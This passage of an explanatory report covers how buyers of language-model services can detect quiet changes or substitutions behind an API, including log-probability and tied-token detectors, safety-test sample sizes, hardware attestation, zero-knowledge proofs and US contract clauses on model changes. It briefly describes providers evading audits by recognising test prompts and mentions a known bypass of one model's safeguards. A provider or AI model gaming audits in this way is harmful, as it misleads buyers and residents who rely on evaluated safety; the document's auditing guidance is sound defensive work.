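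S = average over tokens of |mean log-probability before − mean log-probability after|

If one token's average moves from −1.2 to −1.5 and another's from −2.0 to −1.9, S is (0.3 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.2. Shuffling the requests between the two periods shows how often chance alone would produce a value that large.

With this method, sending one request an hour for a year costs about $0.14 at the GPT-4.1 prices the researchers used, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing at the same rate. On altered versions of five small open models, the method had a ROC-AUC of 91.5%, compared with 67% for Model Equality Testing and 50% for guessing. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example.

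The researchers also monitored 189 live endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. No provider confirmed any. Lambda and Nebius replied that they couldn't share details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. To avoid false alarms, the researchers counted a change only if S rose above 1.0, which means that probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. The live monitoring was therefore much less sensitive than the laboratory tests and probably missed small changes.

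None of the 37 changes was at OpenAI, where the researchers tracked 19 endpoints, including the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06. That snapshot's fingerprint kept changing in Ristea and Mavroudis's later study, which fits the idea that most fingerprint changes barely affect a model's output.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes without log-probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter returned. It uses prompts on which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At a temperature of zero, tiny differences between servers determine which token the model returns, so the answer might begin with "Yes" half the time and "The" the other half. A slight change to the model usually breaks the tie, and one of the two openings stops appearing.

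Checking five such prompts three times each, every hour, would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices and give a ROC-AUC of 90%. The researchers found at least one suitable prompt for 78% of 131 endpoints. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and detected lasting changes at 8. Together AI's public changelog explains one of these changes. On January 29, 2026, the company began sending requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

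An integrator using GPT-6 Astra would have trouble with this method, because Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature. Both detectors are also poor at picking up new filters. A new system prompt from the provider would probably affect the answer to "x", since the prompt comes before "x" in the model's input, but a retrained biology classifier would let "x" through as before. To monitor filters, the agency would need requests that come close to triggering them, such as a harmless letter from a doctor about chemical exposure.

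### Substitutions that output tests miss

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested whether outsiders can detect a provider that quietly serves a cheaper version of a model. They trained text classifiers to tell four models' answers from those of their 8-bit versions, but these were right only about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Asking the models about themselves didn't help, because they could name their model family but were right about their size or precision less than 5% of the time. Benchmarks were not much more useful, since Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on a broad knowledge test and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%.

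Model Equality Testing also did poorly, detecting 8-bit versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time. For a larger model, it did no better than chance when only a fifth of the answers came from the 8-bit version. Gao and colleagues reported much better detection of 8-bit models, and the reason for the difference isn't clear. Cai and colleagues point out that different serving software can make the same weights look like different models, so a positive result doesn't prove substitution.

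The method based on tied tokens came out later and is much more sensitive to small changes. Its laboratory tests covered fine-tuning, pruning (deleting some of the weights) and random noise, but not quantization. The tests also altered the whole service at once, so they don't show how well the method would catch a provider that sends a tenth of its traffic to a smaller model.

A dishonest provider could also recognise test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) makes this harder by using ordinary questions and asking each one only once. For each question, the tester collects one answer from the API and many from a local copy of the model. The tester then uses the local copy to score how predictable the words in each answer are, and ranks the API's answer among the others. If the models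 are identical, the ranks spread evenly across questions, with about a tenth of them in the lowest tenth. The test detected quantized models better than Model Equality Testing for the same number of API calls, but it requires public weights because the tester has to run a local copy.

For closed models, Ristea and Mavroudis suggest splitting the test prompts into two sets. The tester publishes one set so that others can repeat the check, and keeps the other secret, replacing it from time to time. If answers to the secret prompts shift while answers to the public ones stay the same, the provider may have adapted its system to the public test.

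### How many safety questions to ask

A change detector can't tell the agency whether its assistant has become less safe. For that, the agency has to ask safety questions and count the failures before and after. The number it needs each time is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. Take the earlier example in which a looser filter raised the share of harmful answers from 2% to 6%:

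n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0564) / 0.0016 ≈ 372

So the agency needs about 375 prompts before the change and 375 after it. With 200 before and 200 after, it would detect the change only a little over half the time. Detecting smaller changes or rarer failures requires many more prompts.

| Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Prompts needed each time |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | About 375 |
| 2% | 3% | About 3,800 |
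| 0.2% | 0.6% | About 3,900 |
| 0.02% | 0.06% | About 39,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 3 in 10 million | About 78 million |

To detect a tripling of the failure rate, the tester needs about ten times as many prompts for every tenfold drop in the original rate, so an agency can't test for very rare failures with ordinary questions. It can use difficult prompts that make the assistant fail more often, which reduces the number needed to a few hundred. But the result then measures how well the assistant resists those prompts, not how often residents see a harmful answer.

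An agency should run its baseline test when it accepts the service, because if it first becomes suspicious in December, it can't go back and test the system as it was in June. If it repeats the test every week at the 5% level, it should expect two or three false alarms a year from a system that hasn't changed, so repeating a failed test before complaining to the integrator would be sensible.

### Attestation from inside the provider's hardware

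A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a computer whose contents the machine's operator can't read or alter. Attestation is a signed statement from the hardware about what the enclave is running. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could build a model API this way:

1. The processor starts a virtual machine in protected memory and computes a hash of the core operating system and start-up files. Engineers call this hash a measurement.
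2. A program among the start-up files checks the disk that holds the rest of the software.
3. The software that runs the model checks the hash of the weights.
4. The software creates a cryptographic key, and the hardware signs a report that ties the key to the measurement.
5. The customer checks the signature, compares the measurement with the expected value, and confirms that the connection uses the same key.

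The graphics processor needs similar protection, which NVIDIA's recent chips offer. The serving software has to be public so outsiders can work out what the measurement should be, but the weights can stay secret because their hash is enough to identify them. The slowdown is modest. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter model and 64 simultaneous requests, the enclave reduced output from 971 to 943 tokens a second, or about 3%. With a single request, it reduced output by about 15%.

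A measurement covers only what is inside the enclave. If the provider runs its biology filter on a separate server, it can replace the filter without changing the attestation. The same is true of a system prompt that other software adds before the request arrives, unless the enclave signs the prompt too. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses one signature to cover the system prompt, inputs, model and output. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes also signing the filtering policies, sampling settings and serving code, with a timestamp. That would cover much of the agency's configuration record, though not the policy manual or the benefits calculator.

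Another design attests the filter but not the model. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), the enclave measures a public filter at start-up and loads the developer's private agent afterwards. A user can verify that the filter ran on a particular answer. The integrator could use this to prove that version 6 of its self-harm detector was active, but the proof wouldn't identify the model behind the answer or show that the detector works well.

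Attestation shifts the buyer's trust to whoever controls the signing keys, usually the hardware maker, such as Intel for its own enclaves or AWS for Nitro Enclaves. If AWS attested a model that it also hosted, the customer would be relying on AWS for both the service and the proof. Ristea and Mavroudis warn that attestation doesn't protect against a provider that controls the whole attestation system, and that the provider also has to set up the enclave correctly. The evaluators must also have recorded the measurement when they ran their tests. Without that record, the agency could prove that its system hadn't changed since June, but not that it was the one in the report.

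Buyers can't yet get this verification from the largest providers. *Beyond Training* (2026), a September survey of ways to verify AI systems, reports that Google and AWS sell enclaves to cloud customers but don't offer them through their model APIs, and that OpenAI and Anthropic don't document any such service. According to the survey, the technology is ready enough that providers could meet a legal requirement within two or three years.

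An integrator could put an attested gateway in front of a closed model's API. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) tested one with 30 live requests to a model identified as gpt-5.5. Checking the attestation took about 5 milliseconds and opening an encrypted session took about 4, each once per session, while a typical request took more than 3 seconds. Such a gateway can help show that the integrator didn't divert requests to a cheaper service. It can't show what happened after the requests reached the developer, so the buyer still has to trust the developer about which model answered.

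### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a particular model produced a particular answer, without revealing the model's weights. The buyer doesn't have to trust a chip maker, but producing the proof takes far more computing than producing the answer. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a comparison from November, puts the proving time of published systems at about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token, so proving a 300-token answer would take between 6 seconds and four and a half minutes. The two systems with a reported baseline were roughly 10 to 1,000 times slower than running the model without a proof.

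The time needed for cryptographic proofs of inference is falling quickly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for one run of a 7-billion-parameter model with zkLLM, a proof system from 2024. *Sable* (2026) needs 40 to 64 times less time than zkLLM per parameter and token, partly because of better hardware, but it doesn't yet keep the weights secret, which a developer of a closed model would need. Like attestation, a proof about the model doesn't cover a filter or router outside the proven computation.

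### Content hashes for open models

For models with public weights, a buyer can already use Replicate's hashed deployments to partly check that the served system is the evaluated one. Abraham and Bucknall explain that an evaluator can record the hash during a test and later check that the deployment is bit-for-bit identical.

The hash specifies which package the customer is requesting, but the customer still has to trust Replicate to run it. The hash also doesn't show that the package faithfully reproduces the developer's model. In 2024, Gao and colleagues found that Replicate's version of Llama-3 70B gave different answers from Meta's weights. A buyer could check the host's claim without special hardware by downloading the weights and running the rank-based test against the hashed version.

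### Which question each method answers

*AEX* (2026), a proposal for tracing requests and answers through several companies' APIs, compares verification methods by the question each can be used to answer. The useful questions for a buyer are whether something changed, what changed, and whether the current system is the one the evaluators tested.

| Method | Did something change? | What changed? | Is it the tested system? |
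|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated safety questions | Yes, if failures rise enough | No | No |
| Log-probabilities or tied tokens | Yes, but filters are mostly invisible | No | Can only rule it out, if the evaluators saved a baseline |
| Model Equality Testing | Yes, for larger differences | No | Can only rule it out, if the evaluators saved answers |
| Rank-based test | Yes, for public weights | No | Can only rule out a match with the public weights |
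| Content hash | Yes | Only that the package differs | Yes, if the host is honest |
| Attestation | Yes, for measured layers | Yes, if each layer has its own hash | Yes, for measured layers |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes, for the proven computation | Only that the proven model differs | Yes, for the proven computation |

Outside tests can't identify a cause directly, but the integrator can narrow it down by sending the same prompts to the full assistant, to the host's API without the integrator's prompt or tools, and to the developer's own API. If only the assistant's answers change, the cause probably lies with the integrator or the agency. If the host's answers change as well but the developer's don't, the host is the likely source. A change in all three points to the developer. This method could fail if several companies made changes in the same week, but the agency would at least know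 whom to ask first.

Ristea and Mavroudis recommend outside tests for continuous monitoring, and recommend attestation for high-stakes regulatory decisions. The agency can start with the monitoring, which costs a few dollars a year, and run its 375 safety questions whenever the detector goes off. It should also run them on a schedule, because a new filter might not set off the detector.

### Terms that discourage testing

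A buyer may need permission to run these checks. Abraham and Bucknall found that the terms of six of the nine developers they studied restrict benchmarking, or restrict competing uses in ways that could deter it. Cohere's terms explicitly prohibit access "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses about competing products, which might cover a buyer's test. Together AI, which hosts models, prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

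An explicit ban and an ambiguous clause carry equal weight in the count of six. A benefits agency isn't building a rival model, so the five broader clauses probably wouldn't stop it from testing its own assistant. A university that also trains models, or an integrator that sells its own, has more reason to worry. In July 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause of this kind, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. But OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case is weak evidence of how a developer would treat a customer or an academic.

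Some of the best testing methods may look suspicious to a provider. Ristea and Mavroudis advise testers to vary their accounts, locations and patterns of use so that the provider can't recognise them. People who abuse a service do the same things, so a tester who also sends harmful requests could plausibly lose their account.

Abraham and Bucknall propose a safe harbour, a rule that would protect people who benchmark a system in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose, and notify the provider within a fixed period. Abraham and Bucknall point to similar protections in copyright, financial regulation and whistleblowing.

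A safe harbour for testers should require notice only after a test, because a provider notified beforehand could prepare for it. A strict ban on commercial purposes would exclude the specialist firms that an agency would most likely hire, and perhaps the integrator too, so it would be better to protect paid testers as long as their payment doesn't depend on the result. A safe harbour also wouldn't oblige a provider to return log-probabilities or offer attestation. A government buyer can negotiate a right to test in its own contract without waiting for a safe harbour.

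## What purchase contracts require when the system changes

A standard contract clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, gives US federal agencies a right to test. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the federal government, wrote the clause and made it mandatory in new AI contracts from October 19, 2026. Sellers must also report certain changes for the worse and try to let the government use a new model for a few weeks before they withdraw the old one.

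### Which purchases the clause covers

GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a change to its own purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause stays in force until GSA withdraws it or replaces it with a regulation, which the public could comment on first. Contracting officers, who sign and manage federal contracts, may also add the clause to existing contracts.

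*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley (2026), says the clause applies when the government buys a language model, chatbot, agent or similar tool in which the model is a material feature and handles government data. It doesn't apply if a contractor uses AI only on its own internal systems. The clause would cover a federal version of our benefits assistant, but not a consultant's use of a chatbot to tidy up a report.

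Our imaginary agency belongs to a state, so the clause doesn't apply automatically. The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defined "Government" as any entity that may buy through GSA under two sections of federal law. One of those sections lets states use some GSA contracts for information technology. A state can also copy the wording into its own contracts. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private companies borrow the clause's structure, but warns them against assuming they have GSA's bargaining power. In our example, the agency copies the final text into its contract with the integrator.

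The clause overrides any conflicting terms of service between the agency and the integrator, so the agency can test even if the integrator's standard terms prohibit benchmarking. But the integrator's own contract with the host may contain the same prohibition, and the agency's test questions will reach the host through the integrator's account. The agency should ask the integrator to get the host's permission before it starts testing.

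### How the terms changed between March and October

GSA released its first draft on March 6, 2026, and extended the comment period to April 3 after an outcry from contractors, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). It published a second draft on June 17 and took comments until August 3. The main terms on changes and remedies developed as follows.

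| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes for the worse | Within 7 days of identifying them | Within 7 days of identifying them | Within 7 days of identifying them, if the change is material |
| Time to test a successor model | 30 days for major versions, 15 for minor; reasonable effort | Same | Same, with an exception when a third party retires the model |
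| Advance notice of planned changes | 30 days, mainly for new or changed service providers | 30 days, for any planned material change to the service | None mentioned in Zava's account |
| Government's right to suspend use | Until the seller fixes the problem | Until the seller fixes the problem | At any time |
| Seller's liability for shutdown costs | No cap | A percentage that the contracting officer fills in | 25% of the affected order |

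GSA narrowed the seven-day notice requirement, though the wording changed little across the three versions. The June draft required notice of any change that "materially increases output bias; decreases safety guardrails or behavioral constraints", or makes the output less accurate. Because of the semicolon, a buyer could argue that "materially" applied only to bias and that the seller had to report any weakening of the guardrails, however small. The final text covers only a "material change that materially increases" bias, weakens guardrails or degrades performance. An integrator that learns of a slightly looser filter now has a stronger argument that it doesn't have to report the change.

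The June draft's 30-day advance notice could have been much more useful to a buyer who relies on evaluations. It covered adding, replacing or "materially changing any LLMs", and GSA had defined a large language model system unusually broadly. *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration's Request for Comment* (2026) quotes the definition, which included system prompts, configurations, knowledge bases, retrieval, guardrails and monitoring systems, and so most of the deployment configuration. On this reading, a contractor would have had to tell the government 30 days before any planned material change to a filter or prompt, whether the change made the system better or worse.

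BSA, a trade association for software companies, asked GSA to drop the surrounding layers from the definition and cover only the model. Wiley's list of notable changes to the definitions in the final clause doesn't include this one, which suggests the broad definition may remain. But Zava describes the final terms on system changes without mentioning a general 30-day notice. A buyer who wants advance notice should check that its own contract requires it.

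The March draft also said the AI system must not refuse requests because of the seller's "discretionary policies", although GSA added that this didn't require retraining the model or altering its weights. A seller could have complied by loosening its filters or changing the system prompt for government users. An evaluation of the ordinary commercial product would then have covered the same weights as the government's version, but not the same safeguards.

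GSA also weakened one part of the testing right. The March draft required contractors to provide tools for running the government's benchmarks automatically on the production system, but the final clause requires only "best efforts" to do so. However, the government can now suspend use of the system at any time, without waiting for a performance problem.

### What sellers objected to

Many companies that sell AI to the government don't make it. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents government contractors, objected in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that these companies can't force a model developer to warn them about changes and often learn of one only if the developer publishes release notes. It asked GSA to require notice only of changes that the contractor knew about or could reasonably discover from the developer's disclosures.

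That objection fairly describes our integrator's position. Most hosts and developers won't disclose the version of a filter, so an integrator can hardly promise to report every change to one. The objection is weaker for the seven-day notice because the deadline starts only when the contractor identifies the change, so an integrator that doesn't know its host has loosened a filter hasn't missed it.

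This protects honest integrators, but it also discourages them from testing. An integrator that tests its assistant every week will find and have to report more harmful changes than one that never tests. The two earlier drafts partly countered this by requiring contractors to evaluate the system's outputs regularly against verified facts. The Coalition objected to that too, arguing that only the developer can change how the underlying model behaves. But a contractor can measure a model's answers even if it can't fix them, and the agency mainly needs the measurement.

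BSA similarly complained that contractors can't "flow up" requirements to developers. Its members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere, which develop models and could accept such requirements. Small integrators do face this problem, but partly because BSA members offer terms that customers can't negotiate.

The Coalition also suggested that GSA negotiate terms directly with the leading AI companies and publish a list of approved companies for contractors to use. This seems the most practical of the industry's proposals. A developer may ignore one integrator's request for advance notice of filter changes, but would find it harder to ignore the federal government. GSA would have to negotiate only once with each developer, instead of leaving hundreds of contractors to try separately.

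The June draft passed duties down according to a company's role, such as developer or operator. GSA removed those roles from the final clause, which follows a principle that Bruce Andrews of the chip maker Nvidia had expressed as "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." The clause now applies to subcontractors that work on the AI system and process, transmit or otherwise handle government data.

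This could leave out the developer. If a cloud host runs the model on its own machines and the developer never receives residents' messages, the developer may not count as a subcontractor, even though it can still retrain the safety classifier it supplies with the model. The host would have to comply with the clause but might not know about the retraining, because the developer might not have to tell anyone. Defining subcontractors by who receives the data makes sense for privacy, the clause's main subject, but works less well for safety.

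Public reaction to the final text mostly concerned other issues. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, found commenters relieved that GSA had cut most of the language about "unbiased AI principles", a presidential-order requirement that several considered unworkable. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the final terms a significant improvement. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation worried that the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase the clause doesn't explain. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, thought parts of the clause could still discourage technology companies from selling to the government.

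McSherry's concern does bear on safety testing, because the same paragraph lets the government test for safety, truthfulness and ideology with benchmarks it doesn't have to disclose. The March draft also gave the government ownership of those benchmarks, while BSA wanted it to use widely available tests instead. Secret questions are better for detecting a seller that tunes its system to pass, but a seller accused of ideological bias based on a test it can't see would have reason to complain. The agency could keep its safety questions private and still publish its method and scoring rules.

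### Time to test a new model

Before a contractor discontinues or replaces a model, it must use reasonable efforts to give the government access to the successor alongside the old one. The minimum overlap is 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The March draft of this term had the same two periods and also required only "reasonable effort", although the law firm PilieroMazza described the June version as far less burdensome.

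Running both models together lets the agency send them the same questions on the same day. If the new model refuses more requests, the agency knows that a harder test isn't the cause. Fifteen calendar days contain 10 or 11 weekdays, which is about as long as METR had for its work on Claude Mythos 5.1. The agency could run several hundred questions in that time, but the integrator would have little time left to fix any problem the agency found.

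The March draft didn't define major and minor versions, so sellers could have used their own numbering. A developer might halve its customers' testing time by calling a new model 5.3 instead of 6, even if the weights would be the same under either name. The right also applies only when a contractor discontinues or replaces a model. A new filter, prompt or routing rule normally wouldn't trigger it, so the agency would have no guaranteed time to compare the new one with the old.

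The final clause also has an exception for models that a third party retires. The contractor must then report the retirement within five business days of hearing about it, and make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it's available. Our integrator doesn't decide when the developer retires a model, so this exception would apply to most of its replacements. The government can rely more on getting the full 30 days when it buys directly from the developer.

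In a recent example from Zava, Anthropic notified developers on September 30, 2026, that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 61 days later, and recommended Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement. An integrator that received the notice that day would have had five business days, until October 7, to tell its customer, leaving 54 days for testing. If a host had also taken five business days to pass the notice on, the customer would still have had more than six weeks.

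A delay in passing on notices does little harm when the developer gives two months' warning. If the developer gave only two weeks, an integrator that took five business days to pass on the notice would use up half of that time. Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 in June left customers no time to compare the model with a successor. A contract can't prevent a suspension like that, but the agency can ask the integrator to keep a second model tested and ready.

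Zava also noticed that OpenAI planned to shut down its Evals dashboard and API, which customers use to run tests, on the day Sonnet 4.5 retired. A customer that had built its tests there would have had to rebuild them during the weeks when it needed them. The agency should keep its questions, expected answers and scoring code in files it can use elsewhere.

### When the host loosens a filter

On Monday, November 2, the cloud company that hosts the benefits assistant's model loosens its self-harm filter without changing the model's name. Customers had complained that the filter blocked too many harmless messages. In the host's tests, the change fixes most of those complaints, but the share of dangerous requests that get a harmful answer rises from 2% to 6%.

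If the host has accepted the clause and considers the change material, it has seven days to report it. The host tells the integrator on November 9. The integrator agrees that the change is material and takes another seven days to tell the agency, on November 16. At 500 conversations a day, residents will have had 7,000 conversations under the new filter by then. The clause sets a deadline for the contractor, but it isn't obvious whether a subcontractor gets a separate seven days or has to report sooner. The integrator's contract with the host should settle this.

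The host could also decide that the change isn't material. It might reason that 94% of dangerous requests still fail and that the service as a whole has improved. It would then send no notice, and the integrator would have nothing to pass on.

The integrator must pass these terms on to subcontractors that handle the residents' data. If the host won't accept the clause, the integrator may have to choose another host or, if its own violation is material, report it to the agency within 72 hours. The Coalition considers refusal likely because the large providers use standard terms and don't certify compliance for individual contracts.

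| Situation | Who must tell the agency? | What does the agency learn? |
|---|---|---|
| Host accepts the clause and reports the change | Integrator, within 7 days of identifying the change | What changed, why, how the host tested it, and any harm found |
| Host accepts the clause but considers the change immaterial | Nobody, unless the integrator identifies a material change itself | Nothing, unless it tests the assistant |
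| Host refuses the clause | Integrator must report a material violation within 72 hours | That the terms don't reach the host, but perhaps nothing about the filter |
| Developer changes its own filter without telling the host | Nobody, until the integrator identifies the effect | Nothing, unless it tests the assistant |

If nobody sends a notice, the agency has to rely on its right to test the assistant as residents use it. Suppose it repeats its 375 safety questions on December 1 and finds three times as many harmful answers as before. Once the agency shows the integrator this result, the integrator has identified a decline and has seven days to describe the change that caused it. But the integrator doesn't know what changed. It can compare the assistant with the host's API to narrow down the cause, and it can ask the host, which may not reply.

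The agency has the right to suspend the assistant while it waits, but residents would then have to phone an office that may already have long queues. The agency might prefer to have the integrator add its own stricter self-harm filter, which wouldn't require the host's help.

### What the notice leaves out

A notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the seller evaluated it and the negative effects the seller found. According to the March text and Zava's account of the final text, the notice doesn't have to give the date the change took effect. Without a date, our agency wouldn't know which conversations to review for harmful advice, or whether its last safety test came before or after the change.

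The seller doesn't have to supply an identifier for the old or new configuration either. The March draft didn't require one, and Zava mentions no such requirement in the final terms on notice, testing or records. The agency could receive an honest, detailed notice about the filter and still not be able to match it to a published evaluation, because the evaluators would have had no identifier to include in their report.

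The clause does require the contractor to provide one useful record through a documented API, a summary of the system's intermediate actions, routing decisions and retrieved sources. This applies only where the system performs and records those steps. The agency could learn from the summary that a smaller model had answered a resident's question, but not which version of the self-harm filter had checked the answer, unless the contractor chose to include that. The March draft also required the record of a routing decision to include the reason for it.

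The June draft gave contractors 120 days from the start of work to disclose their models if the contract set no earlier date. An agency that chose an assistant because of a safety evaluation should know the model's exact name before it signs, so it needs to put an earlier date in the contract. The draft also let contractors withhold trade secrets from their documentation (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). A seller could use such an exception to withhold a system prompt, but it would have less reason to withhold the prompt's hash.

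A clause that requires notice only of changes for the worse also depends on someone's judgment of what is worse. A seller could sincerely regard an update like Anthropic's looser biology classifier as an improvement not worth reporting. But if a buyer's evaluation measured how often the old classifier blocked dangerous requests, the result would no longer apply, whether the new classifier was looser or stricter.

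Stricter filters can also harm residents. If the host had tightened the self-harm filter and it began blocking crisis-line numbers, the agency could argue that performance had got worse and that the host should therefore have given notice. The host might reply that it had strengthened a guardrail. The simplest solution is to require notice of every filter change that could affect an agreed test, so neither side has to decide first whether the change was good.

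Our agency could fix much of this by adding four things to the contract: a configuration identifier in every answer, notice whenever filters are tightened or loosened, the time of each change, and a deadline that starts when the change takes effect. The March draft would have let the parties revise the change-management terms for each order, so they could have added these requirements there, but a seller could also have negotiated them away. The integrator also needs the same promises from its host, or it will be promising information it can't obtain.

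### How other public buyers handle changes

In its April 2025 memo M-25-22, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells federal agencies buying AI to arrange for notice before a vendor adds new AI features or components, and for regular monitoring of the system's performance. Unlike GSA's seven-day notice, this notice comes before the change and applies even if the new feature doesn't make anything worse. But a retrained filter may not count as a new feature, and each agency has to work out the details in its own contracts.

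A companion memo, M-25-21, requires agencies to test AI before using it in high-impact decisions and to keep monitoring it afterwards. The March draft of the GSA clause required contractors to provide information for the impact assessments that agencies must write under that memo. So a federal benefits office would have to keep testing even if its contractor reported no changes.

The EU's model contractual clauses for AI, which public buyers can adopt voluntarily, follow the AI Act more closely. In the version for high-risk systems, the supplier must update its technical documentation after a substantial modification, and the buyer can audit the supplier's compliance. An audit could reveal more than a benchmark, since the buyer may be able to inspect records as well as the system's answers. But the buyer has to know when to request an audit. The duty to update documentation also depends on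 the same uncertain definition of a substantial modification.

Australia's government standard exempts third-party software from mandatory version control, so an agency that buys a hosted assistant may need to get version information through its contract.

| Rule | Notice of changes | Right to test again | Staying on the old version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSA clause | Within 7 days of identifying a material change for the worse | Yes, on the system as deployed | Temporary overlap with a successor, with reasonable efforts |
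| OMB memos | Before new AI features or components | Regular monitoring, with testing for high-impact uses | Left to the contract |
| EU model clauses | Updated documents after a substantial modification | Audit of compliance | Left to the contract |
| Australian standard | Left largely to the contract for bought products | Left largely to the contract for bought products | Left to the contract |

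None of these rules makes a purchase depend on testing by a government AI institute, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The US presidential order behind the "unbiased AI principles" does tell federal agencies to buy only models that follow those principles. Under the final GSA clause, contractors provide documents and testing methods related to the principles if the government asks. The March draft mentioned system cards as acceptable documentation, but many don't identify the exact snapshot the developer tested.

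If a buyer did require a result from a government institute, the buyer would have to specify the safeguards as well as the model. The US Center tested Fable 5 with both its old and its new safeguards, so "tested by the Center" would describe two versions of the product, one of which customers can no longer use. The institute would have to publish an identifier for each version, and the seller would have to include the matching one in its answers.

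### Keeping the old version

An agency that tests a successor and finds it worse may want to stay on the old model. A benefits office, for example, might reasonably have avoided Fable in June until Anthropic corrected its weaker responses to people who talked about suicide. But an agency can stay on the old model only if someone keeps it available. OpenAI could restore the previous GPT-4o in 2025 only because it still had that version and could serve it.

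GSA's clause gives the agency time to discover such a problem but doesn't let it keep the old model if the new one fails. The agency can complain, suspend the service or look for another supplier. It might get better terms by agreeing on pass marks before signing and requiring the integrator to offer a different model if the new one misses them.

Sellers have good reasons to resist a general right to stay. A model has to be loaded on expensive chips even when few people use it. Suppose an old model needs eight chips at $3 an hour each, and the host keeps two copies running in case one fails. That costs 2 × 8 × $3 × 8,760 hours, or about $420,000 a year. If our agency were the only customer left, with 500 conversations a day, it would cost about $2.30 per conversation. Twenty customers of that size could share the same machines for about 12 cents per conversation. (The prices are invented,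 but the cost per user will rise as other customers leave.)

Supporting several models also makes safety work more expensive. A filter that reads a model's internal activations has to work with that model's weights. If a developer supports five models and updates its filters every month, it has 60 combinations to test each year, compared with 12 for a single model. It might reasonably spend less effort on a model that only a few agencies still use, which would leave those agencies with familiar weights but poorly tested safeguards.

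Freezing the whole configuration would be worse, because the agency would also keep every known weakness. A customer with an absolute right to the June version of Fable could have kept the exact system evaluators had tested, including a known way to bypass its cybersecurity safeguards. The software that serves the model also needs security repairs, which a freeze would prevent.

Old hardware eventually fails or becomes too expensive to run. A host can move the weights to newer chips, but the move may slightly change some answers. A promise to keep the same weights for three years is therefore easier to fulfil than a promise to keep the same behaviour. The host should test the model again after the move, even though nobody has retrained it.

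These objections are strongest against keeping everything unchanged indefinitely. Our agency could instead pay to keep the old weights for another six months if the successor fails agreed tests, much as companies pay for extended support for an old operating system. The developer could still repair the filters and serving software. The agency would have to rerun its safeguard tests after those repairs. It could keep using its earlier results about what the weights can do while it looked for a better replacement.
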